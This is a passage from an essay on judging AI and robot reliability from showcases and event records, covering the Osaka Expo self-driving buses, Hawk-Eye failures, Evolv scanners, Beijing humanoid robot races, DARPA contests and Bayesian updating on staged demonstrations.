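Osaka Metro, which operated the self-driving buses at Expo 2025 in Osaka, Japan, published much better records. It ran large buses between a car park and the Expo site, and smaller ones on a route around the site (Osaka Metro, 2026). The site route was 4.8 kilometres long, according to the company's preliminary report (Osaka Metro, 2025). The car park buses were approved for Level 4 self-driving on only about 2.5 kilometres of their route, at up to 35 kilometres an hour, according to Japan's transport ministry (2025), and always had an attendant on board.

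| Service | Automated distance | Accidents listed |
|---|---|---|
| Car park buses, Level 4 | About 1,500 km | 0 |
| Car park buses, Level 2 | About 11,500 km | 1 |
| Car park buses, driven by hand | None | 1 |
| Buses around the site | About 35,300 km | 0 |

The accident under manual control happened on 28 April 2025. A driver parked an empty bus, the parking brake did not engage, and the bus rolled into a low concrete wall. The self-driving system caused the accident. It had detected a network error and reset itself, but a wrong setting in the reset blocked communication inside the vehicle, including the signal to the brake. A count limited to accidents in self-driving mode would omit it.

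On 21 July, a bus at Level 2 with seven passengers scraped a kerb for three metres. The bus had to load the next part of its map on a bridge, but its processor was overloaded and the map arrived late. The bus switched to satellite positioning and then back to the map, which placed it further left than it was. It steered right, towards the kerb, before the driver could react. Nobody was hurt in either accident.

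The clean record at Level 4 covers so little driving that it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with one accident every 500 kilometres. The buses around the site drove much further, but their record is still compatible with one every 12,000 kilometres or so. In the American figures that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers had a reported crash about every 850,000 kilometres. The buses would have had to drive about 72 times as far without a crash to support a claim that they crashed no more often than human drivers. The comparison is rough, because the human figure counts only reported crashes and few drivers report minor ones such as scraping a kerb.

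Osaka Metro had prepared the roads as well. Magnetic markers and special paint helped the buses stay in lane, and some traffic lights sent the buses their signal timings by radio. When weeds beside the route kept triggering the brakes, staff cut the weeds. A bus company could do all this on its own fixed route, so the results may apply to similar routes, but not to streets without such equipment.

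Passengers took more reassurance from the rides than one uneventful trip can justify. In a survey on the buses around the site, 17.6% said that before their ride they had associated self-driving buses with a high level of safety, and 27.4% did so afterwards. The share who were uneasy about having no human driver fell from 18.6% to 7.5%.

### What one accident can reveal

A single accident tells us almost nothing about the accident rate. The Level 2 accident in Osaka, after about 11,500 kilometres, is compatible with a true average of one accident every 2,400 kilometres or one every 200,000 kilometres. But investigators can learn exactly what went wrong, and the cause may affect every vehicle of the same type.

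In August 2025, for example, a bus operating at Level 2 in a trial in Hachioji, western Tokyo, suddenly turned left and hit a roadside tree, and three people had minor injuries. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2025) traced the turn to a design flaw, present since development, that made the bus use an old target position. Engineers reproduced the flaw in simulation. This type of bus had already received Level 4 approval elsewhere. Its uneventful trips had added to its record of success without revealing the flaw. After the crash, engineers could check the other buses for it.

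Inspections can find faults before an accident happens. In September 2025, Japan's transport ministry ordered a check of all 317 buses delivered by EV Motors Japan, which built the car park buses in Osaka. Friday Digital's *Frequent Malfunctions Raise Questions About the Future of Osaka's Expo EV Buses* reports that 113 had defects. The defects were in the vehicles, not the driving software, but passengers depend on both.

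### Line calls at Wimbledon and goals in football

In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye, an electronic system that tracks the ball with cameras and calls when it lands out. During a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, someone switched the tracking off by mistake. The system missed three calls in one game, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*. One was for a ball that Kartal hit long.

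The organisers blamed human error, but players depend on the cameras, the software and the operators together. A test that measured only how accurately Hawk-Eye locates the ball would have missed this failure. The design also made the failure hard to notice, because the system is silent when a ball is in, so silence during an outage can be mistaken for a decision that the ball was in. The club then removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand, as Morse reported for CNN. That change addresses this cause but not others that could silence the system.

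A tournament has tens of thousands of points, so three missed calls are a tiny share. But one mistake caused all three, and they all affected the same match.

Hawk-Eye also makes a system for football that sends a signal to the referee's watch when the ball crosses the goal line. In 2020, Aston Villa's goalkeeper carried the ball over the line in a match against Sheffield United, and the watch did not vibrate. The goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had blocked the cameras' view of the ball. Officials had tested the system before the match and found that it worked, but such a test could hardly include players crowded together in the goalmouth. The video referees, who might have corrected the mistake, did not intervene.

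The frequent description of this as the first error in 9,000 matches combines two different statements. Hawk-Eye said that it had not seen this level of obstruction in over 9,000 matches, according to the Premier League's *MW30 VAR review*. Sky Sports reported that it was the system's first failure since the Premier League introduced it in 2013. At 380 matches a season, the league had played only about 2,600 matches with the system when it failed.

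The choice of denominator makes a large difference. One failure in 9,000 matches would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in no more than about one match in 1,900. One failure in 2,600 matches would support a limit of only about one in 550. Matches may not be the best unit either, since many have no close call on the goal line. If one match in ten had a close call, the 2,600 matches would contain only 260 tests of the system. The hardest of these would probably involve several players around the ball, because that is when the cameras are most likely to lose sight of it.

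Even so, this record is far stronger evidence than any single event. A system that failed in one match out of 100 would get through a single final 99% of the time, but would have almost no chance of getting through 2,600 matches with only one failure. The record is also a good guide to future matches, because the system does the same job in every match and the next match will resemble the last. Television replays provide an independent check, so a missed goal is unlikely to go unnoticed. Police have no similar check for wanted people who walk past a camera without triggering an alert.

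### From stadiums to schools

A long record at events is less useful to a buyer who will use the system elsewhere. The American company Evolv makes walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to look for weapons without making people empty their pockets. Stadiums and concert halls use them, and the company also sold them to many schools.

Spectators at a stadium mostly carry phones and keys, but pupils carry laptops, ring binders and metal water bottles. Suppose the scanner flags 5% of spectators but 40% of pupils because of these items. A school with 1,000 pupils would have to check 400 of them every morning. If one of those 400 had a knife, precision would be 0.25%.

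A stadium's safety record doesn't show whether its scanner finds weapons. Most stadiums would go a season without a shooting even if they had no scanners, so such a season is nearly as likely with a bad scanner as with a good one. Quick entry is evidence that the scanner causes few delays, which is an advantage, but not that it would detect a gun.

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceiving customers by claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. According to the FTC's complaint, a scanner at a school had missed a knife that was later used to stab a student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which caused many more false alarms. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to make unsupported claims about its scanners and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

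Evolv replied that the case was about its past marketing, not about whether its technology worked. The FTC did not establish how many weapons the scanners miss, and one missed knife isn't enough to estimate a rate. But it does disprove a claim that the scanners detect all weapons, and schools had bought them partly because of the company's claims. A school could learn more by having staff carry test weapons through the scanner in ordinary school bags, then counting how many weapons the scanner misses and how many unarmed pupils it stops.

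## Contests that record failures

Contests let the public count how many robots attempted a task and how many failed, because the organisers fix the task in advance, list the entrants, publish rules on human help and record who fails. A school can similarly count what its scanner misses by sending a known number of test weapons through it.

When the organisers choose the task, a company can't limit itself to the one thing its robot does well, and a list of entrants makes failed attempts hard to hide. Both support the second premise, that what people saw was not picked for success. Rules on human help support the third premise, that the AI did the work, or at least let spectators know how much of it people were allowed to do. The record of failures supports the first premise, that there were enough trials, since every entrant adds a result whether or not it finishes. But most of these trials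 involve different robots, so a contest with 100 entrants may provide very little evidence about any one machine, even if it reveals a lot about the field.

Contest rules usually do nothing to support the fourth and fifth premises, because a team can enter a robot that nobody can buy, and a racecourse may have little in common with a warehouse.

### Two half-marathons in Beijing

On 19 April 2025, about 20 humanoid robots attempted a half-marathon in E-Town, a technology district of Beijing. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) describes one robot that fell at the starting line, one whose head came off and one that broke into pieces. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, fell once and used three batteries. A man ran ahead of it with a signalling device on his lower back, and the robot copied his movements. Operators with joysticks ran beside most of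 the others, and some robots were on leashes.

Counts of the finishers differ. Bloomberg reported that four of 21 robots finished within the four-hour limit, while Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) gives six of 20 teams. Two robots may have finished after the limit. Some of the other teams never planned to finish. The team behind Little Giant, a robot 75 centimetres tall, planned for it to run only the first three miles.

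The rules let teams substitute robots in return for a time penalty, so a team that finished had not necessarily used one robot the whole way. One team crossed the line third but dropped to fourth because using three substitutes added more than an hour to its time. The team complained that the organisers had changed the rule to its disadvantage.

A year later, 102 teams took part and 47 finished, according to *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026). The winner was a Lightning (translated as Flash in some reports), a model made by the Chinese phone company Honor. It found its own way around the course in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the men's world record.

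| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 or 21 | 102 |
| Teams that finished | 6, or 4 within the time limit | 47 |
| Time limit | 4 hours | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| How the winner found its way | Followed a human runner | Navigated by itself |
| Remote control | No separate group | Separate group, with times multiplied by 1.2 |

The winning robot was 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, but the share of teams that finished rose only from about 29% to 46%. Even if teams in both years had the same chance of finishing, a gap that large would appear about 15% of the time. The evidence of improvement looks stronger if the 2025 count includes only the four robots that finished within that year's time limit. The share then rises from 19% to 46%, a gap that chance would produce only 2–3% of the time.

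Robots that navigated by themselves seem to have finished about as often as those with an operator. Before the race, 38% of the teams were in the autonomous group, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). That would be about 39 of the 102 teams, and 18 of them finished. In the remote-controlled group, 29 of about 63 finished, so both rates are about 46%. Teams chose their own group, and the strongest ones may have preferred autonomy, so the similar rates don't show that operators made no difference.

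The winning robot steered itself, but it might not have finished without its handlers. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that it crashed into a barricade, fell, and waited for them to set it upright. In *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, Jones (2026) describes another robot that fell flat at the starting line. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that the rules allowed staff to step in for autonomous robots in four kinds of situation. Staff followed in vehicles in case a battery ran low or overheated, and could change one in under ten seconds without restarting the robot.

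A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded rule violations, battery changes and penalties, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). A buyer could use such records to work out how many times per kilometre each robot needed help, which would be more useful than its finishing time.

### How the race discounted remote control

The fastest robot in 2026 did not win. It was also a Lightning, but an operator controlled it remotely, and it finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds. Sun (2025), in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, a Chinese report on the plans for the race, gives the scoring rules:

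autonomous result = running time + penalties

remote-controlled result = 1.2 × running time + penalties

Leaving penalties aside, the 1.2 coefficient raised the remote-controlled robot's time from 48:19 to about 57:59, more than seven minutes behind the autonomous winner. It would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win. Before the adjustment, the autonomous robot took only 4.4% longer than the remote-controlled one, so any coefficient above 1.044 would have produced the same winner.

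The coefficient formally discounts runs that had human help, but nobody derived it from a measurement of how much the operators contributed. Liang Liang, of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, told Xinhua that its purpose was to encourage research on autonomous navigation. People with other purposes may need a different discount. Someone who wants to know whether a robot can find its own way should ignore a remote-controlled run, however fast it was, while an engineer who wants to know whether the motors can run for an hour without overheating has little reason to discount it.

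A flat coefficient also does not reflect how much an operator does. One who steers only at sharp corners incurs the same penalty as one who steers throughout. A time penalty for each intervention would reward teams that need less help. If each one added two minutes, a robot that finished in 48 minutes would score 54 minutes with three interventions and 88 with 20. But judges would have to agree on what counts as an intervention, which is difficult when someone is holding a joystick the whole time.

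The discount applied only to times, so a remote-controlled robot that reached the finish line still counted as a full finisher. The 47 finishers include 29 that had an operator, so the right figure for a claim about autonomous robots is 18.

### A mapped course and a robot built to run

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Scientific American that the 2026 race was "just a stupid publicity stunt". He objected that the robots ran on a course mapped in advance, did not interact with people and showed nothing about safety. He pointed out that human runners don't need support vehicles or a map of the track.

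The preparations support what he said. The organisers assigned each team a helper for tasks such as mapping the course and setting up communications (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). A week before the race, more than 70 teams took part in a full-scale overnight rehearsal (Beijing Municipal Government, *Race to Start This Weekend!*, 2026). Barriers kept the robots away from the human runners.

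Still, the course was harder than a running track, with more than ten types of terrain, turns of nearly 90 degrees and slopes of up to 8%. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, accepted that the robots were autonomous "for that particular task". He compared them to early self-driving cars that could stay in a lane. He thought a more interesting test would be to put a robot in an unfamiliar place and ask it to get through a crowded market without hitting anyone.

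Brooks's criticism is weakest on hardware. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors could already handle short runs, but that cooling limited longer ones. Lightning, which has liquid cooling, ran for 50 minutes. An analyst had estimated that Unitree's G1 could work for 5 to 15 minutes before it had to stop, so Lightning's run is an advance for anyone who wants robots to work longer.

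It is less clear how much of the advance would carry over to a working robot. Ding noted that the fastest robots had huge hip and knee motors, light shins and feet, and arms just big enough to help with balance. A robot that has to lift boxes needs heavier arms, which would make it slower and might make it hotter. Tiangong Ultra was also built specially for the 2025 race.

The winner was also the best of 102 entrants, but in a contest people can look at the others too. Photographs published by Xinhua show that at least five Lightning robots finished, three autonomous and two remote-controlled. Even if no other Lightning robots started, five finishes in five attempts would support a claim of only 55% reliability. Handlers also had to pick up at least one of the five.

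### Sprints, shirts and shopping

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026, with 1,301 matches in 51 events, compared with 487 matches in 26 events a year earlier. Thirty events were sports, and 21 were practical tasks in settings such as homes, hotels, factories and shops. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) lists the often-quoted totals of 666 teams and 2,056 robots as registrations, so they don't show how many robots competed.

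More than 40% of the events required full autonomy, according to Huawei, a technology partner of the Games quoted by SBS. The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced in April that the 100 metres would become fully autonomous. Wang (2025) reports in *Guangdong humanoid robots sprint to victory at Beijing world games* that only the winner ran without remote control in 2025. The winner took 21.50 seconds, while two of its rivals had run nearly 20 seconds in the semi-finals, according to *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025).

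Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026) reports that all five finalists in 2026 beat Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds. Tiangong Ultra won in 8.64 seconds. The organisers had banned remote control, so the improvement can't be due to more skilful operators. Robots had also beaten Bolt's record before the final. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) lists times of 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds in the heats for Tiangong robots from different teams, followed by 8.86 seconds the night before the final.

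The robots were much worse at stopping than at running. After the final, several, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier. Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra lowers 100 meter record again to 8.64 seconds*, citing the Associated Press, reports that staff used fire extinguishers and eventually carried almost all the runners away on stretchers. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two robots that beat Bolt's time on the first day had also hit the wall.

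All five finalists succeeded under the rules of the race, because the clock stops at the finish line. A warehouse manager who sent five robots down an aisle and had to carry most of them back would consider the same result a serious failure. Teams had little reason to sacrifice speed for better brakes, so the crashes may reflect the rules more than how well such a robot could stop if its designers made that a priority.

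The practical events came closer to ordinary work. Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) describes continuous tasks that lasted up to 20 or 30 minutes. In the home event, robots had to tidy objects, handle clothes, respond to new instructions and then return to their earlier task. In the shop and restaurant events, they had to understand requests, use tools, restock products and deal with surprises. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* reports that robots in another event had 30 minutes to charge three cars and put the connectors back.

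Long tasks give a robot far more chances to fail than a nine-second sprint does. A robot that acts once every ten seconds performs 150 actions in 25 minutes, so even a 1% failure rate per action would ruin most runs unless the robot could correct its mistakes.

Robots from the Chinese company Galbot won gold in the home, restaurant and shop events. Those medals are hard to interpret without completion rates. A sprint time shows how fast a robot ran, but a robot could win a tidying event with 90% of the objects in the right place or with 30%, as long as its rivals did worse.

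Participants' accounts suggest that there were many failures. In Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), the Unitree engineer Gao Naixiang mentions interrupted movements, errors in recognising objects and failed grasps. Even on the track, the small amount of handling and coordination needed to pass a baton made a large difference. Only one team completed the 4 × 100 metres relay and reached the final.

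Tang Jian is the chief technology officer of the centre that developed Tiangong Ultra. A day after the centre's robot beat Bolt's record again, he gave current humanoid robots 60 points out of 100 and said the other 40 depended on fine-tuned control that stays stable over long periods. He had good reason to give a higher score, which makes his estimate more believable, although it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

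Another Chinese contest that August tested factory work. CRI's *Finale des Wettbewerbs für humanoide Roboter in Beijing abgehalten* (2026), a German-language report, describes a final with 213 university teams and about 350 robots. Full-size humanoids competed without remote control for the first time. They had 50 minutes to sort car parts, load and unload production lines and carry out inspections, using only their own sensors. One contestant, Li Zixiang, said that the industrial setting was very different from his laboratory and that his team's robot needed to cope better with the unexpected. The setting was a replica of a factory, which is presumably still more orderly than a real one.

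### From desert races to robotaxis

An earlier series of contests shows how long it can take to turn a winning machine into a service. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none finished. It held another race the next year, and several vehicles completed the course. DARPA had kept the exact route secret until shortly before the start, so teams could prepare for desert driving but couldn't rehearse the course as the robot teams did in Beijing.

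The 2005 race showed that a vehicle could drive itself a long way across rough ground. It provided much less evidence about driving on city streets, since the course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. Ten years later, people close to the technology still underestimated the remaining work. In a 2015 talk recounted by Understanding AI, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure his son wouldn't need one. In 2016, Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021.

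In 2026, nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car, though Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, completes about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California. The desert race showed that driverless cars were possible but gave no useful indication of when customers would get them. Understanding AI attributes much of the delay to the enormous number of unusual situations on real roads, along with legal opposition and the work of maintaining a fleet.

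In 2015, DARPA held the finals of another contest, the Robotics Challenge, in which robots attempted tasks from a simulated disaster, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door and turning a valve. Operators could help from a distance, but DARPA deliberately made the communication link unreliable. A robot that could continue by itself when the link failed lost less time, so the contest penalised dependence on human help without anyone having to choose a coefficient. The unreliable link was also realistic, since communications may fail in a real disaster.

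Many of the robots fell over, and clips of the falls spread widely. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, could kneel down and roll on wheels, which made it less likely to fall. Falls are still a problem for companies that sell humanoids. Agility Robotics keeps its deployed robots inside enclosures, away from human workers, according to Understanding AI. It plans to have robots working around people soon, and these would slow down or stop when someone comes too close.

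Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology get from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in under ten years. That is one experienced person's rule of thumb, and much of his experience predates current AI. Faster learning from fewer examples could shorten that time, but it would do little to speed up the parts that depend on hardware, safety approval and months of running without a breakdown.

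Contests also give sceptics reason for caution, because a public failure can quickly go out of date. Driverless vehicles failed to cross a desert in the 2004 race but succeeded by the end of 2005. A year after robots fell apart at a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, robots outran the best humans over that distance, which spectators could reasonably have expected to take many years.

Failures go out of date in a way that successes don't. Once a robot has run a half-marathon, a later fall can't show that robots are unable to run one. A failure shows only that a particular machine could not do something on a particular day, and engineers can often learn from it what to fix. Some teams at the 2026 race, for example, used liquid cooling, which lowered the temperature of the main joints from 70–80°C to about 60°C, according to China Today.

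The failures of 2025 were still good evidence about that year's robots, and a company that refused to buy one that spring would have been right. Some things also improved more slowly than others. The next race is due on 18 April 2027, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026). Buyers would learn more from how many robots finish without anyone having to pick them up than from a faster winning time.

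## How much a showcase should count

Suppose a café manager watches a robot make three good cups of coffee at a trade fair and thinks about buying one. Three cups can't prove that the robot is reliable, but they are some evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, lets the buyer work out how much. The method has four steps:

1. State the claim as a task, the conditions and a failure rate.
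2. Write down how probable the claim seems before the showcase.
3. Estimate how probable the showcase would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false.
4. Divide the probability if true by the probability if false. This is the likelihood ratio. Multiply the odds from step 2 by it to get the new odds.

### The claim and the starting belief

"The robot works" is too vague to test. A better claim is that the robot will make whatever customers order in this café, without help, and get 95% of orders right. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the only alternative is that it gets 50% right.

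People can disagree even about whether a single run succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot poured the ice, hesitated, and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends that someone who won't be judging the trials write a detailed definition of success before they begin. For the coffee robot, the definition should specify whether a run that leaves a puddle in the saucer counts as a success.

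A single failure rate may not be enough either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. A café might put up with a robot that gets 5% of orders wrong, but not with one that scalds 5% of customers, so it needs a separate, much stricter limit for scalds. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the difference between an agent that is always safe and one that causes a disaster 1% of the time.

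Staff often know best which failures matter. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to turn their concerns into things an evaluator can measure. In its example, a rail operator wants to use an AI tool that ranks job applicants, and one concern is whether the tool will save staff time or create rework. The café could similarly measure how many minutes staff spend cleaning up for every 100 cups.

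The prior, or starting belief, would best come from the record of similar machines, but few such records exist. A rough substitute is Rodney Brooks's rule of thumb that a new robot technology rarely leaves the laboratory in under ten years. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, adds that it takes at least those ten years to reach 99.9% reliability, and another ten for each further nine. By that rule, a task that robots first managed in a laboratory in 2020 would not reach 99.9% before 2030, though the café's target of 95% is much easier to reach.

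Suppose the buyer estimates a 20% chance that the robot is 95% reliable. Writing the estimate down before the fair makes it harder to change it afterwards to justify a decision.

### Three good cups at face value

A robot that is 95% reliable makes three good cups in a row 85.7% of the time (0.95³), and one that is 50% reliable does so 12.5% of the time (0.5³). The likelihood ratio is therefore 6.86. The prior odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 6.86 gives new odds of 1.71, or a 63% probability that the robot is the 95% reliable one.

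The buyer's belief has more than tripled, but this assumes the three cups were all there was to see. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on Read the Sequences, uses a biased coin to explain the difficulty. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

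If the speaker chose those three flips beforehand, the chance that the coin favours heads is now 89%. If the speaker mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is only 6%. The speaker says the same words in both cases. In step 3, the buyer therefore has to estimate the probability of seeing this showcase given how the company decided what to show, not just the probability of three good cups.

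### What a hidden helper does to the evidence

Now suppose that an employee with a controller watches the robot and rescues 80% of its failures before anyone notices. If the robot's own success rate is p and the helper rescues a share r of failures, the audience sees a success with probability

p + (1 − p) × r

The 95% robot now appears to succeed 99% of the time and the 50% robot 90% of the time. Each good cup has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and three together have a ratio of 1.33. The buyer's belief rises from 20% to 25% instead of to 63%.

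If the buyer thinks there is an even chance that somebody is helping, the answer is 35%. This is below the midpoint of 25% and 63% because a good performance also makes help more likely. A buyer who expected a poor robot should be more suspicious that somebody is helping after three perfect cups than before.

More cups would raise the belief, but slowly. Going from 20% to 95% would take seven good cups in a row if the buyer knew that nobody was helping the robot, and 46 if the buyer knew that a helper was rescuing 80% of failures.

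### Why a failure counts for more

The audience sees a failure only if the robot fails and the helper doesn't rescue it. This has probability (1 − p) × (1 − r), which is 1% for the better robot and 10% for the worse one. Without a helper, the figures would be 5% and 50%. The worse robot is ten times as likely to fail visibly with or without a helper, because the helper rescues the same share of each robot's failures.

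| What the buyer sees | Belief with no helper | Belief with a helper who rescues 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| One good cup | 32% | 22% |
| One spilled cup | 2% | 2% |

A visible failure therefore counts as much as it would without the helper, while a success counts for much less. But this holds only if the helper catches the same share of each robot's mistakes. Suppose the worse robot makes the same mistakes so often that the helper learns to catch 90% of them, while the helper catches only half of the better robot's rare mistakes because they are unexpected. The audience would then see the better robot fail 2.5% of the time and the worse one 5% of the time. A spilled cup would have a likelihood ratio of only 2, and the buyer's belief would fall from 20% to 11%.

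The venue can also cause failures. Suppose interference in a crowded hall causes one cup in ten to spill, whichever robot is making it. Without a helper, a spill is then 3.8 times as likely with the worse robot as with the better one, instead of ten times. With a helper who can rescue the robot's own mistakes but not those caused by the hall, the ratio drops to 1.7. If a showcase has a hidden helper and an unreliable venue, neither a success nor a failure is strong evidence of how reliable the robot is.

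When a demonstration fails, it can be hard to tell whether the stage or the product is at fault. Meta's smart glasses failed twice on stage in September 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg blamed the conference Wi-Fi both times. Meta's CTO, Andrew Bosworth, later blamed an overloaded server for the cooking assistant's failure and a software bug for the missed video call. He said these were failures of the demonstration, not of the product, according to Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* (2025).

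That fairly describes the first failure, if the server was the cause, but not the second, which came from a bug in the glasses' own software.

UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) reports that Zuckerberg failed to answer the call four times in a row. If the four failures were independent, the likelihood ratio in the coffee example would be 10,000. But by Bosworth's account, the same bug blocked all four calls, so they count as a single failure. He also said that Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without encountering the bug. Taken literally, that figure is still compatible with a bug that affects up to about 3% of calls.

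Journalists had tried video calls on the glasses and found that the calls worked, which is better evidence about the product than Bosworth's explanation. UploadVR also points out that he never explained why an overloaded server would make the assistant tell the cook that he had already combined his ingredients. UploadVR suggests that the server might have been repeating answers stored during a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration.

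An exhibitor who blames the hall for a failure can repeat the task somewhere quieter the next day. Until then, the buyer should ask whether the alleged cause could also occur in a café.

### Questions for the presenter

The buyer can test each of the five premises by asking the presenter a question. In the table, each reassuring answer leaves the buyer's belief after three good cups at 63%. The last column shows the belief if one answer is worrying and the others are reassuring.

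| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer | Belief after the worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many attempts did you make? | Only these three cups | Ten sets of three, of which we are showing a perfect one | 25% |
| Who stepped in, and when? | Nobody, and here is the log | A helper rescued one of the three cups | 8% |
| Is this the version on sale? | Yes | No, and it is only as likely as not to perform the same | 42% |
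| Who chose the drinks? | Visitors, at random from the menu | We did, and even a poor robot gets this one right 95% of the time | 20% |

The fifth question is about staffing and the rest of the setting. The answer affects both the buyer's belief and what the buyer should expect given that belief. Suppose a helper was rescuing 80% of failures at the fair, which puts the belief at 25%. If the café will have an equally good helper, the next order has a 92% chance of coming out right. With no helper, the chance is 61%, so a buyer who forgot to ask about staff would see the robot do well at the fair and then lose about two orders in five at the café.

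The effects of worrying answers also compound. If the company made ten sets of three and a hidden helper rescued 80% of failures, even the worse robot would almost certainly produce at least one perfect set, so the buyer's belief would stay at 20%.

It matters a great deal who chose the inputs, even when the inputs look similar. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two control programs that made a pair of robot arms fold a T-shirt, with five runs from each of five starting positions of the shirt. One program succeeded in 72% of runs and the other in 80%. Both succeeded every time from three of the positions, so a presenter who used only those three would have seen either program succeed in all 15 runs.

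A good log of interventions has to record what kind of failure each one prevented. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry on or intervenes. In their invented example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that listed only "four errors" would not rule out that all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

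Nobody can observe how a run would have ended without an intervention, but analysts can sometimes estimate it from what was recorded beforehand. The company should therefore keep the video from before each intervention so that someone else can make that estimate.

The setting can affect how well a robot performs even when its software is unchanged. In one set of trials, Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding program succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the starting positions. After they reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight runs from the same positions. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. A café is likely to differ from a trade fair by more than the laboratory changed when it was reorganised.

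### What published guides ask for

Roboticists have been giving this kind of advice for years. Robohub's *Hizook on video ethics in robotics research* (2012) describes an article that criticised research videos for creating false impressions of what robots could do. According to Payne's summary, the article covered teleoperation, scripts, sped-up footage and tethers (cables that may hold a robot up or supply its power), and suggested ways to disclose each.

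Ars Technica's June 2026 guide covers much the same concerns. Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, advises viewers not to assume that a robot is autonomous unless the company explicitly says so. He also tells them to check the playback speed and to ask whether the robot has worked in that place before. The same advice was still necessary 14 years later, which suggests that voluntary disclosure has not become routine.

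These guides help viewers spot human assistance and slow robots, but viewers can't answer most of the guides' questions by watching the video. They also can't tell from the Ars Technica guide how much each answer should change their minds. Sergey Levine, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that getting a robot to pour wine from any bottle into any glass anywhere is much harder than getting it to do a backflip in one demonstration. He wants large evaluations in real environments, which only a company or laboratory can run.

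Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote for people who can test robots themselves. They recommend defining success and recording which parts of a task the robot completes. They tested one program that made robot arms flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. It completed the task in only 4 of 23 runs, but it flipped the pancake in all 23 and usually failed when it tried to pick the pancake up afterwards. An audience would have overrated the program after seeing only the flip and underrated it after seeing only the final score.

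Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue that managers need evidence about what happens when people use an AI system at work. Their white paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a project based at Virginia State University, and divides evidence into three layers. Benchmarks give abstract knowledge of what a model can do. Pilots, audits and incident reports give knowledge of one setting, and studies that follow many sites over time give systematic knowledge.

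A demonstration provides less evidence than the first layer, because a benchmark at least counts failures. A deployment at an event can reach the second layer if somebody keeps records, as the evaluators did in Paris.

FRAME plans a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of remote participants carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and describe how they used, adapted or gave up on them. A "metrics hub" would then turn the results into indicators for managers. The project would measure differences between users, which don't appear in a demonstration by a presenter who knows the product well.

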